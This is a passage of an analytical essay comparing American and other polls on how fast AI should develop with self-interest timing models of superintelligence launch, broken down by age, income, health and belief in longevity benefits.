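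People in parts of Asia may be more favourable to fast AI development, but the evidence is indirect. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) summarises a KPMG study of 17 countries from early 2023, in which 86% of people in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore were confident that their government could regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. People with this confidence do not necessarily want AI sooner, but they have one less reason to want it later. If opinion depended only on the need for longer lives and higher incomes, people in India should be more impatient for AI than people in Japan, and these figures are at least consistent with that. However, differences in trust in government would produce the same pattern, and respondents in China may also be less free to criticise their government.

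*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studied the views of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries on military AI. Support fell as machines took over more of the decision, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries. On this subject, at least, Chinese and Western respondents share the wish to keep a human in charge.

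### Changes since 2023

YouGov ran an early poll on slowing AI for AIPI on 18–21 July 2023. Of the 1,001 people who took part, 72% preferred slowing down the development of AI and 8% preferred speeding it up, as Axios reported that August. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, asked in the same year whether AI development was too fast, and only 49% said it was. Another 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain. Because these two polls from the same year differ so much, the drop from 72% in 2023 to 64% in September 2026 does not by itself show that Americans have relaxed.

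The Sentience Institute asked a question similar to Pew's from February 2026. Between the two surveys, the share of respondents answering "too fast" rose from 49% to 63%, while the share satisfied with the pace fell from 30% to 19%. The surveys used different samples and wordings, so the size of the change is uncertain, but its direction is probably right.

General worry about AI has changed less. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited was 9% in June 2026, half what it was in 2021. AIPI's surveys show no growth in concern either, with 62% somewhat or mostly concerned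 in July 2023 and 56% in June 2026.

Most of the change in mood took place in the first half of 2023. AI has become far more capable since then, but the share of people who say they are mainly concerned has hardly changed. This suggests people formed a general impression of AI early on and have not revised it with each new system. Expectations about particular harms have worsened more recently. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

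In September 2026, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The 64% in AP-NORC's poll a week later was practically the same as the results from February and May, so there is no sign of a large shift in opinion.

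Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on the pace of AI. In YouGov's poll of late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's poll the shares were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. Fortune notes that President Trump had meanwhile pushed back against a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Republicans may have followed his lead. It is hard to be certain because the pollsters and the wording differed, but if a president could move views about pace that far in four months, those views would be rather shallow.

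### When another option is available

AIPI's survey of June 2026 contains an unusually clear test of how firm these views are, because the same people chose between the same policies in different pairs. One option was no regulation. Another was a ban, which would make it illegal for now to build AI more powerful than today's, until further research had proved it safe. The third was guardrails, meaning compulsory safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models. The results in AIPI's tables are:

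| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the ban falls from 63% to 21% when the alternative is guardrails rather than no regulation. An organisation could accurately quote the first row to show that Americans demand a halt, or the last row to show that they reject one. In the same sample, 82% had just agreed that companies should show they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it. That requirement is close to the ban, but most of those who agreed with it evidently did not think of it as a call to stop.

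Australians responded the same way when Minderoo removed the balanced option. People in both countries most firmly reject unsupervised AI. They seem to have weaker views on how fast supervised AI should advance, which is the question timing models address.

Support falls somewhat when voters hear opposing arguments. When AIPI told voters that safety tests before release might slow innovation and give the government too much control, 71% still supported a bill to require them and 13% opposed it. With a similar warning, 59% supported the existing programme of government testing and 23% opposed it. In 2023, AIPI also asked a more detailed version of its question about slowing down. According to the Sentience Institute, the share for slowing down stayed at 72%, while the share for speeding up rose from 8% to 15% as some undecided people came to support it.

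### China, cures and jobs

Most American voters reject the usual political argument for speed, that China will otherwise develop powerful AI first, when pollsters put it to them. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, only two in ten chose rapid development when the question gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for it. In a July 2024 AIPI poll that Public Citizen cites, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to make the United States the first country with extremely powerful AI.

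Most Americans do not give competing with China in AI high importance, even though few think the United States is ahead. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% thought the United States was, with a third unsure. In the same survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly fewer than half gave competition with China that much importance, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

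China does affect opinion when the proposal is to cooperate with other countries. When AIPI asked about shared international safety standards and warned that adversaries like China might carry on without restrictions, 55% were in favor and 26% opposed, the narrowest margin for any safety measure in the survey. Even so, fear of rivals seems to make people want more control over AI at least as often as it makes them want faster development. Asked to choose, 71% said keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage mattered more than giving developers the freedom to innovate.

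Cures are the benefit that matters most in Bostrom's calculations. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 8% thought it a bad one. For superhuman AI, the corresponding item was "ending disease, aging, and death", which 58% thought a good reason and 22% a bad one. Many respondents thus accept medicine as a good reason to build advanced AI but still want proof of safety first.

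None of these polls reminded people that some patients who might otherwise have lived will die during a delay. The Axios Harris poll came closest by mentioning delayed breakthroughs, but a breakthrough need not be medical. It is unknown how many of the 77% would still have chosen the slow option if the question had given a number of deaths.

Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that in a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want it restricted. This fits the economic models in which workers gain from a slower transition, but it doesn't show that people answer out of fear for their own jobs. Quinnipiac University found that 70% of people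 expected fewer jobs in general, while only 30% of employed people were concerned about AI making their own job obsolete.

The Future of Life Institute asked respondents to rate 12 separate risks as reasons not to develop advanced AI. Between 59% and 66% called each of them a good reason, with mass unemployment at 61% and the possible extinction of humanity at 66%. The percentages would probably have varied more if people had weighed each risk separately, because the risks differ so much in severity. Many respondents seem to have applied one overall attitude to AI to the whole list. The 23% who called extinction a bad reason not to develop AI may have thought it unlikely, or they may have been confused by the double negative.

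### Who paid for the polls

Many of the most striking figures come from organisations that advocate a position on AI. AIPI favours a cautious approach, as Axios noted when it published the 2023 results. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence, ControlAI lobbies for regulation, and Minderoo surveyed Australians for its Safe AI campaign. AP-NORC, Pew, Quinnipiac, Fox News and The Economist have no comparable stake in the results.

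Sponsorship doesn't appear to have produced the majorities, though. Fox News and Gallup both found 80% in favour of caution, and Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that exists to strengthen American competitiveness in AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports one of the lowest recent figures for "too fast", half of 1,502 registered voters in September 2026. Its sponsor, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, would have welcomed a high figure. Bores is a New York politician who was a prominent target of the AI industry during a failed run for Congress.

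A sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of questions and in the publicity. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that only 5% supported fast, unregulated development of advanced AI. In the press release for its call to prohibit superintelligence, its president, Max Tegmark, restated this as "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". The 95% includes people who had no clear view and people who would let companies develop the technology through normal business processes. Public Citizen likewise claims that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI’s development and deployment", but the polls it collects mostly show support for regulation and a slower pace. In one of them, an Ipsos poll from March 2026, 66% thought AI development needed to slow down and 76% thought people needed to keep up with it.

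### How much voters care

Gold reports that the poll for Bores's organisation also asked voters which issues they cared about, and AI came last of 13. That seems at odds with Fox News's finding from May that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation. But people can call any number of issues urgent when asked about each one separately, whereas in a ranking they have to weigh AI against issues such as the cost of living.

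AI might rank low because many voters don't feel that it affects them much. In Fox News's January poll, 53% said AI had not made much difference to their lives. AIPI found that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, so the ranking may change.

Because people give the issue low importance, the pace figures are weaker evidence of what they would choose if the decision were theirs. Answering "too fast" has no consequences for the respondent, and people who have rarely thought about a subject tend to answer from a general mood. The patient in Bostrom's surgery example, by contrast, has a personal stake in the decision and time to discuss it with a doctor. After careful thought, the same public might still favour caution, but each person's choice could also depend much more on their own health and age than an answer given in a few seconds does.

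### Chatbots or superintelligence

Most pollsters let respondents decide what "AI" means, and those who explain it usually describe present-day systems. Quinnipiac University described AI as technology that lets computers do human tasks such as creating text and images and making decisions. In YouGov's poll of late May and early June, 43% of Americans thought AI was currently worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% about the same and 17% better. People who think of AI this way may well be complaining about chatbots, job applications and data centres when they say it is moving too fast.

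The Center for Data Innovation (2024) reported that 40% of UK adults did not know that leading AI laboratories were trying to build superintelligence, and that 21% thought trying to build it was a good idea.

When asked about unfamiliar AI, people seem to draw on their experience with the AI they know. Jungherr and colleagues found that the belief that AI is generally beneficial predicted support for military AI better than views about war or about machines that kill. They suggest that experience with everyday AI devices may matter more than fear of killer robots. They had also expected people who saw greater risks in AI to support its military use less, but these people supported it slightly more, so seeing AI as risky is evidently separate from wanting less of it. Such people may think their own side ought to have a dangerous technology.

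Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey had read a description of superhuman AI, and they were more cautious about it than about expert-level AI. The conflict between the polls and the timing models is therefore unlikely to come entirely from the public thinking of chatbots while Bostrom writes about the end of ageing. Some people who don't think superintelligence would certainly kill everyone are cautious too. In YouGov's poll, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 50% disagreed that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built superintelligence, so at least 15% of the sample held both views, and the true overlap is probably larger. Some of them may still think a catastrophe quite likely, since a person can reject the certainty of death and accept a one-in-three chance of it.

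## How opinion differs by age, income and health

Baby boomers were the generation most in favor of slowing AI down in the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, whereas the timing models predict that this wish would be strongest among the young and weakest among the old. Axios reports that 91% of boomers, who were then about 61 to 79, wanted companies to develop AI slowly even if that delayed breakthroughs, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z adults. Only 9% of boomers chose speed, although Bostrom's constant-hazard formula implies that a person with ten years left should want an immediate launch at any risk of catastrophe below 48%.

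In polls from 2026, older Americans were more cautious about AI than younger ones, about equally cautious, or somewhat less cautious, depending on the question.

### Answers about pace

In YouGov's poll of 9–11 May (2026), 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI development was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. Three weeks later, 18% of people aged 45 and over told YouGov they were content with the pace, compared with 28% of younger adults. But Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) found that between 61% and 65% of every age group answered "too quickly" in February.

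Pew's margin of error is 4.3 points for people under 30 and 3 points for those over 65, so chance could hide a true gap of about nine points between the two groups, in either direction.

The answer options probably matter too. Pew let people say they were not sure about the pace, while YouGov's three answers in early May add up to 100%. Older people tend to be less sure about AI. When Pew asked about its effect on society, 21% of those over 65 were not sure, compared with 8% of those under 30. Suppose the same shares were unsure about pace, and that 63% of each group answered "too quickly". Among people with a view, that would be 80% of the older group and 68% of the younger, which is close to what YouGov found. In that case the two polls would agree fairly well. Older Americans would be less likely to have a view on the pace of AI, but those who had one would be more likely to find it too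 fast.

Mentioning China seems to reverse the age pattern. Balara reports that when a Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between careful AI development and staying ahead of China, those under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to support the slower pace. Six weeks later, Fox News asked only whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, and voters over 65 were more likely to say it was. The same two firms ran both polls in much the same way, so the change in wording probably explains the difference. Some older voters may accept faster AI for the sake of national security, which has little to do with how many years they have left.

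Age differences in views on regulation again depend on the question. In May 2026, 84% of voters over 65 said it was urgent for the government to address AI regulation, compared with 69% of those under 30, according to Fox News. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a smaller difference in the other direction. In June and July, 74% of people under 30 and 70% of those over 65 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to think so, at 64%, as they had been in the spring. This resembles the dip among millennials in the Axios Harris poll. Remaining life expectancy can't explain a dip in the middle age groups, because it falls steadily with age.

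### Who expects harm

Reports that the youngest adults are the most worried about AI are mostly right, but these adults worry more about AI's effects than its speed. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of adults under 30 believed AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. The share among adults under 30 had been 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found that young adults' worry was still rising in June and their excitement was falling.

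Young people have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, bringing it level with the share among people aged 30 to 64. Quinnipiac University found Generation Z the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities. But CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

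Young respondents are more optimistic about AI in YouGov's polls than in other pollsters' surveys. In early May, 33% of YouGov's respondents under 30 were optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, a larger share than in any other age group. Pew and Annenberg recruit at random, whereas YouGov's online panel is made up of volunteers, and young people who volunteer for such a panel may like technology more than their peers do.

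The table below compares these results. The youngest group is people under 30 and the oldest is people aged 65 and over, except that Axios and Quinnipiac University group people by generation. Quinnipiac's oldest group is the Silent Generation, born between 1928 and 1945. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Source | Answer | Youngest | In between | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Develop AI slowly | 74% | 63%, 77% | 91% |
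| Balara, December 2025 | Careful, not rapid, development | Higher | – | Lower |
| Fox News, January 2026 | Too quickly | Lower | – | Higher |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Too quickly | 61–65% | 61–65% | 61–65% |
| YouGov, early May 2026 | Too fast | 64% | – | 79% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Faster than expected | 54% | 49%, 50%, 54% | 42% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Regulation is urgent | 69% | – | 84% |
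| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Too little regulation | 74% | 64%, 67% | 70% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Bad for society | 48% | 39%, 38% | 35% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Bad for the country | 47% | 42%, 40% | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | More harm than good in daily life | 55% | 52%, 57%, 58% | 48% |

Young people are now clearly more pessimistic than older people about whether AI will harm society. There is no good evidence that the age gap in views on the pace of AI has changed over time. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 17 points in the Axios Harris poll and 15 points in YouGov's poll a year later, but the questions differed too much for the two-point difference to be evidence of a change.

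The figures on harm also weaken one defence of the timing models, that older people may be cautious because they think AI is more dangerous. Older people are less likely than the young to expect harm from AI, and they expect more benefit from it in medicine. Annenberg found that 63% of people over 65 thought AI would have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 43% of those under 30. The defence could still be right, because a person could expect AI to do society more good than harm over ten or twenty years and still fear a catastrophe that kills everyone.

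Few people of any age think AI is advancing too slowly. Only 2% of Pew's respondents said so. People over 65 make up just over a fifth of American adults, so even if all of those respondents had been over 65, about nine in ten people that age would have answered differently. AP-NORC's September figure was higher, at 8%, so the share among older people could be larger, but Labow breaks that figure down by party, not by age.

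### What else changes with age

Older and younger people differ in more than the number of years they have left, and any of those differences could affect their answers. For example, YouGov (2026) found that younger adults use and trust AI more.

Annenberg's tables allow a rough check on the effect of AI use. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. A third of people over 65 were non-users, compared with 15% of those under 30. If use were all that mattered, about 43% of the older group and 38% of the younger group would expect a bad effect. In fact, 30% of the older group and 47% of the younger group did. Among people who use AI equally often, the gap between the young and the old is therefore probably even wider. For regulation, the same calculation gives a difference of only about one point between the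 age groups. The link between use and opinions on pace may be stronger, but Annenberg didn't ask about pace.

Fear of losing work can't easily explain why older people are cautious, since most of them have retired. In Annenberg's spring survey, 73% of those over 65 were not working and only 8% worried about losing a job or hours to AI. YouGov found that 60% of people under 30 worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families rely on. The polls also show no sign of the rise in support for faster AI after retirement that the economic models suggested. In the Axios Harris poll, caution rose from 77% among Generation X to 91% among boomers, many of whom had retired.

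Older people who still work may differ from other older people, but polls conflict on whether they worry more about their jobs than younger workers do. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 35% of employed boomers were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, compared with 26% of employed Generation Z. Annenberg's figures imply that about 30% of working people over 65 were worried about losing a job or hours, compared with 48% of workers aged 30 to 49.

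Gender and party probably explain little of the difference by age. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, a bigger gap than the one between age groups. But even if women made up 60% of the oldest group and half of the youngest, that would add only one point to the oldest group's figure. Party should make older people look less cautious, because they lean Republican and Republicans are less likely to think AI is advancing too quickly.

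Age is harder to separate from birth cohort, the generation a person belongs to. Boomers may be cautious because they are old or because of when they grew up, and a single poll cannot show which. The timing model predicts that a person becomes more impatient as they age and have fewer years left. That could be true of every boomer even if boomers as a group remain more cautious than millennials. Checking it would require interviewing the same people over many years. Annenberg has interviewed 1,241 people twice, but only about four months apart.

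Older people may also be warier of new technology in general, or less willing to take risks. Pollsters could test the first possibility by asking the same respondents about the pace of another technology, such as gene editing. If older people said that technology was also moving too fast, their answers about AI would be weaker evidence of a concern specific to AI.

An analysis that held several of these factors constant would be more informative than raw percentages. Pew did this for race and found that Asian Americans still used chatbots more and were more optimistic about AI after accounting for gender, age, income and education. It reports no similar analysis for age.

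The raw figures still make it unlikely that the hope of a longer life is the main influence on what people say about pace, but it could have a weaker influence that the figures don't show. If general wariness raised the share of older people answering "too fast" by 20 points and the hope of a longer life lowered it by 5, the result would be the 15-point gap that YouGov found.

### Income

Bostrom's prediction that poor people should want more speed is harder to check. Pew's report breaks down opinions on AI's expected effects by income, but not opinions on its pace. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI is developing faster than people expected, and the answers show no clear trend by income. In households earning under $50,000, 48% of people said it is, compared with 49% in households earning over $200,000.

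Poorer Americans expect less benefit from AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 60% of people in households earning under $50,000 thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 41% in households earning over $200,000. The difference was larger for health care, where 34% of the poorest group and 66% of the richest expected more good than harm. When Pew asked people how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, 17% of those with lower incomes expected a positive effect, compared with 34% of those with upper incomes. The lower-income group was also far more likely to be unsure.

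If poorer people don't expect AI to improve their health care, they see no selfish reason to want it sooner, whatever the timing model implies about their real interests. The threat of job losses also gives them a more immediate reason for caution. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, the share of people who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI was about three-quarters at every income level.

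These comparisons are a weak test of Bostrom's argument, which is partly about people in poor countries. Pew's lower-income group includes three-person households with up to about $51,900 a year, which is a good income in most of the world. Low-income households in the United States also include many students and pensioners, so income partly reflects age. All the age and income breakdowns above are American, and the pattern may differ elsewhere.

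### Health

Illness would be a better test of the self-interest models than age, but the tables in the Pew, Quinnipiac and Annenberg reports do not separate sick or disabled respondents from healthy ones. Age is a poor substitute, though the age groups with the most illness expect the most from AI in medical research and are still no more eager than other groups for AI to develop quickly.

Impatience among the seriously ill would not show up in national totals even if it were common. If the seriously ill made up 5% of adults, two in five of them could think AI was advancing too slowly without pushing the national figure above the 2% that Pew found.

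A pollster could look for this by adding two questions to a large survey, one about the respondent's health and one about how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. About 500 seriously ill respondents would be enough to detect a ten-point difference from everyone else, since Pew's survey had a margin of error of 4.9 points for its 505 Black respondents. The comparison would have to adjust for age and income, because sick people are older and poorer on average. It would also miss many of those closest to death, who are unlikely to answer surveys.

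Interviewing the same people repeatedly would avoid some of these problems. In a panel of several thousand adults, some will learn each year that they have cancer or heart disease. If the hope of a cure affects opinions on AI, those people should become more impatient for advances in AI after the diagnosis than others of the same age who stayed well.

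## Low belief in large effects, and mixed feelings about long life

People who doubt that AI will do much for their health have little reason to want it soon. Someone who expects better chatbots, a few new drugs and a lot of lost jobs can be selfish and still want AI to slow down, because they don't expect the 1,400-year life that Bostrom's results depend on. If most of the public is like this, their reasoning is much like the reasoning in the timing models, and they disagree only about the facts.

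### Self-interest with modest expectations

Americans seem to expect AI to bring ordinary economic and technological change, and in Jones's calculations, such change justified only small risks. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked in *What does the public think about AI?* which past technology came closest to AI in importance, and people tended to name the computer or the internet. Just 7% thought higher wages were a likely benefit of AI.

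The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the public with AI experts and with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. All three groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. An end to ageing would surely belong near the top of that scale. The experts' average was 8.06, up 0.20 in nine months, and the public's was 7.25, up only 0.07.

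The public's expectations look too low, at least on the speed of progress. The median forecast was that the longest software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 would take a human expert three hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed that mark on 8 May, before the survey closed.

But a person can be right about AI's abilities without expecting to live 1,400 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 95 if it progresses rapidly. If a person with 40 years left gained all ten extra years, which is a generous assumption because the forecast is for 2100, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in the launch-or-never calculation would be 20%, or about 9% with a 3% discount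 rate. Someone who discounts at that rate and puts the risk at 10% should refuse to launch.

The same forecasters expect average global life satisfaction to barely change. It was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most of their median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances. These forecasts do not support the versions of Bostrom's model in which life after a success is two or ten times as good.

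However, a median can mislead. An expert whose median forecast is 95 may also think there is a one-in-ten chance that ageing ends altogether, and that chance matters a great deal when the possible gain is 1,400 years.

### Belief in superintelligence

The most direct evidence of disbelief comes from polls by a private individual who pays a commercial platform to survey a few hundred Americans at a time. In mid-2025, 25% of respondents thought superhuman AI would someday be possible after reading a description of it. About half a year later, 35% did. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. If these polls describe the same public, at least 40% of Americans object to building something they either think is impossible or aren't sure is possible. They can hardly have reached that view by weighing its medical benefits against its risks.

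The polls have several weaknesses. The respondents answer online surveys in return for gift cards, and weighting them to match the census can't correct for every way they differ from the public. The platform's rules keep its name secret, so outsiders can't check its methods. With 200 to 500 respondents per question, the margin of error is between four and seven points, and the true rise in belief could be much smaller than ten points. The wording of the questions also affects the results. Support was 12% instead of 6% in a variant about AI that recursively improves itself, although self-improvement is one of the main ways researchers think superintelligence might come about.

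Other polls found far more belief that powerful AI is coming. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of adults expected superhuman AI within five years, and the same share expected expert-level AI within two. Dupont and colleagues found in 2024 that 55% expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. In an older survey described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans gave a 50% chance that such AI would exist by 2026, a much earlier date than experts gave at the time.

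The form of the question probably explains much of this disagreement. People may find it easier to say no when asked whether something is possible than when asked when it will happen, which suggests that it will. The institute's respondents had also just read that several companies were trying to build superhuman AI. Many people probably had no settled view before they were polled, so neither the 25% nor the 49% is a reliable measure of what the public believes.

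Differences between groups are more informative, because everyone in a survey answers the same question. In the institute's survey, 70% of people aged 55 and over expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, compared with 64% of younger adults. Older people were also more likely to oppose developing it under current conditions. Disbelief in the technology therefore can't explain why they are more cautious. Disbelief may help explain the views of poorer people, whom Bostrom also expects to be impatient. In households earning under $50,000, 67% of people expected somebody to develop expert-level AI, compared with 82% in households earning $100,000 or more.

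### What people expect from AI in medicine

When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans how AI would affect 13 areas over the next ten years, medical research was the only one in which optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. The next most favorable result was for government services, where 24% were optimistic and 31% pessimistic. Only 9% of people over 65 expected AI to have a bad effect on medical research, compared with 25% of those under 30.

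"A positive effect on medical research" could mean anything from quicker drug trials to the end of ageing, and people seem to believe in cures much more than in very long lives. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* found in 2013 that 69% of Americans expected a cure for most cancers by 2050, but only 25% expected the average American to live to at least 120 by then. Those answers predate today's AI, but they suggest how a person could be hopeful about AI in medicine without expecting benefits anywhere near as large as those Bostrom describes. Curing most cancers would save many lives, but the people saved would still age and die of other causes.

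Americans have become less open to AI in their own medical care. In January 2026, SSRS (2026) found that 42% of 1,007 adults were open to it, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Yet 51% had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional, according to the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), which commissioned the poll. Some may have done so because a doctor was expensive or hard to reach.

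ACS CAN, the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, found that 33% of the cancer patients and survivors it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on health care, 28% a negative one and 39% a mixture. They were also more concerned than excited about AI, by 46% to 9%, much like the general public. This is weak evidence against the prediction that illness makes people impatient, because many survivors are no longer ill and the questions were about AI's effects, not its pace.

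Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI in medicine and most other areas. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarises a 2024 Pew survey of more than 5,000 Americans and more than 1,000 people who had published research on AI. The gap was marked on medical care, among other areas, and very large on jobs and the economy. Pew Research Center reports that 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. The experts know more about AI, but many also earn their living from it.

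### How much disbelief it takes

The timing model can show how pessimistic about the benefits a person must be before caution serves their own interests. Call *b* the chance, by that person's own estimate, that a successful launch would greatly lengthen their life. If it doesn't, they live out their normal span. Let *V*₀ be the discounted value of their remaining life as it is, and *V*₁ its value with a 1,400-year life expectancy. Launching now is better for them than never launching if

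(1 − *p*)[*bV*₁ + (1 − *b*)*V*₀] > *V*₀,

which rearranges to

*b* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*V*₀/(*V*₁ − *V*₀)].

Bostrom calculates discounted values as *V* = 1/(*m* + ρ). At a discount rate (ρ) of 3%, *V*₁ is 32.6 years, and *V*₀ is 18.2 years for a person with 40 years left and 7.7 years for a person with ten. If the catastrophe probability is 10%, a person with 40 years left gains from a launch only if *b* is above about 14%, and a person with ten years left gains only if it is above about 3.4%. The table gives the thresholds for other catastrophe probabilities.

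| Catastrophe probability | 10 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 14% | 21% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 32% | 48% |
| 50% | 31% | Launch never worth it | Launch never worth it |

A middle-aged person doesn't have to be very sceptical of the longevity benefit to prefer no launch. At a risk of 20%, even someone who gives the benefit a 30% chance should refuse. An old person has to be almost certain that the benefit won't come. These results depend heavily on the discount rate. Without it, the chance below which a person should refuse at a risk of 10% drops to 0.3% for someone with 40 years left and to less than 0.1% for someone with ten.

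Few people seem to be as sceptical as the older person would have to be. *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* reports that students and online workers rated the likelihood of life extension at 40 to 45 out of 100 on average, while committed supporters of life extension rated it at about 90. A rating isn't quite a probability, and the respondents weren't thinking of AI or of treatments that would arrive in time for a 78-year-old. The averages could also include many people who thought the chance was close to zero. Even so, the lowest average is far above the older person's figure of 3.4.

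Doubts about whether superintelligence is possible do not change these limits. If nobody can build it, an attempt to launch it neither cures nor kills anyone. A person who gives it only a one-in-four chance of being possible should therefore cut the expected gain and the expected loss by the same three-quarters, which leaves the decision the same. Sweeping scepticism about AI is thus a reason for indifference, and a person must doubt the benefits more than the dangers to arrive at caution.

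Many people may do that. About two-thirds of the Future of Life Institute's respondents saw a more than 60% chance that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. The institute asked whether various benefits were good reasons to develop AI, but not how likely those benefits were. Significant harm also includes much more than everyone's death.

Moderate doubt has a larger effect once waiting is an option. Write *V*ᵦ for *bV*₁ + (1 − *b*)*V*₀, the value of surviving the launch. The best time to launch is then when the risk has fallen to

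*p*\* = (1 − *V*₀/*V*ᵦ) × (*m*₀ + ρ)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate of safety progress, as before. The bracket is the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch, and the fraction lowers it because a delay makes the launch safer. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait for a person with 40 years left grows from 2.6 years to about 12 if they give the benefit a 25% chance, and to about 20 if they give it 10%. For somebody in middle age, then, ordinary scepticism is enough to turn the model's impatience into support for a long delay. The person with ten years left should still launch at once if *b* is 25%, and should wait less than four years if it is 10%.

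People might also believe in the benefit but expect it to come too late for them. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that AGI, if it came before 2100, would come in 2050. On the constant-hazard assumption, bringing a launch forward from 24 years away to 23 raises the chance of living to see it by 1.4 percentage points for a person with 40 years left, but by only 1.0 for a person with ten, who will probably be dead either way. If the launch is five years away, bringing it forward by a year adds 2.2 points for the person with 40 years left and 6.4 for the person with ten. The prediction that the old should be the most impatient therefore holds only if they expect superintelligence soon. An 80-year-old who accepts the experts' date has very little to gain from bringing it forward by a year. But this can't explain everyone's views, because nearly half of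 Americans told the Future of Life Institute that they expected superhuman AI within five years.

### Whether people want to live much longer

The calculation so far assumes that people would want the extra centuries. In Pew's 2013 survey, 38% of Americans said they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, and 56% said they would not. Yet 68% thought most other people would want them. In the hobby pollster's survey in early 2025, 66% would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, 14% would not and 20% were unsure.

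The questions differed in ways that should affect the answers. Pew's respondents heard about slower ageing and could easily have imagined spending their last 40 years in a nursing home. The later question guaranteed health and youth, and it let people change their minds at any time if they got bored, which removes the fear of being trapped in an endless life. Neither pollster said whether respondents' family and friends would live as long, and people who pictured outliving everyone they loved might well refuse. The surveys were also 12 years apart and used different samples, which could explain some of the gap.

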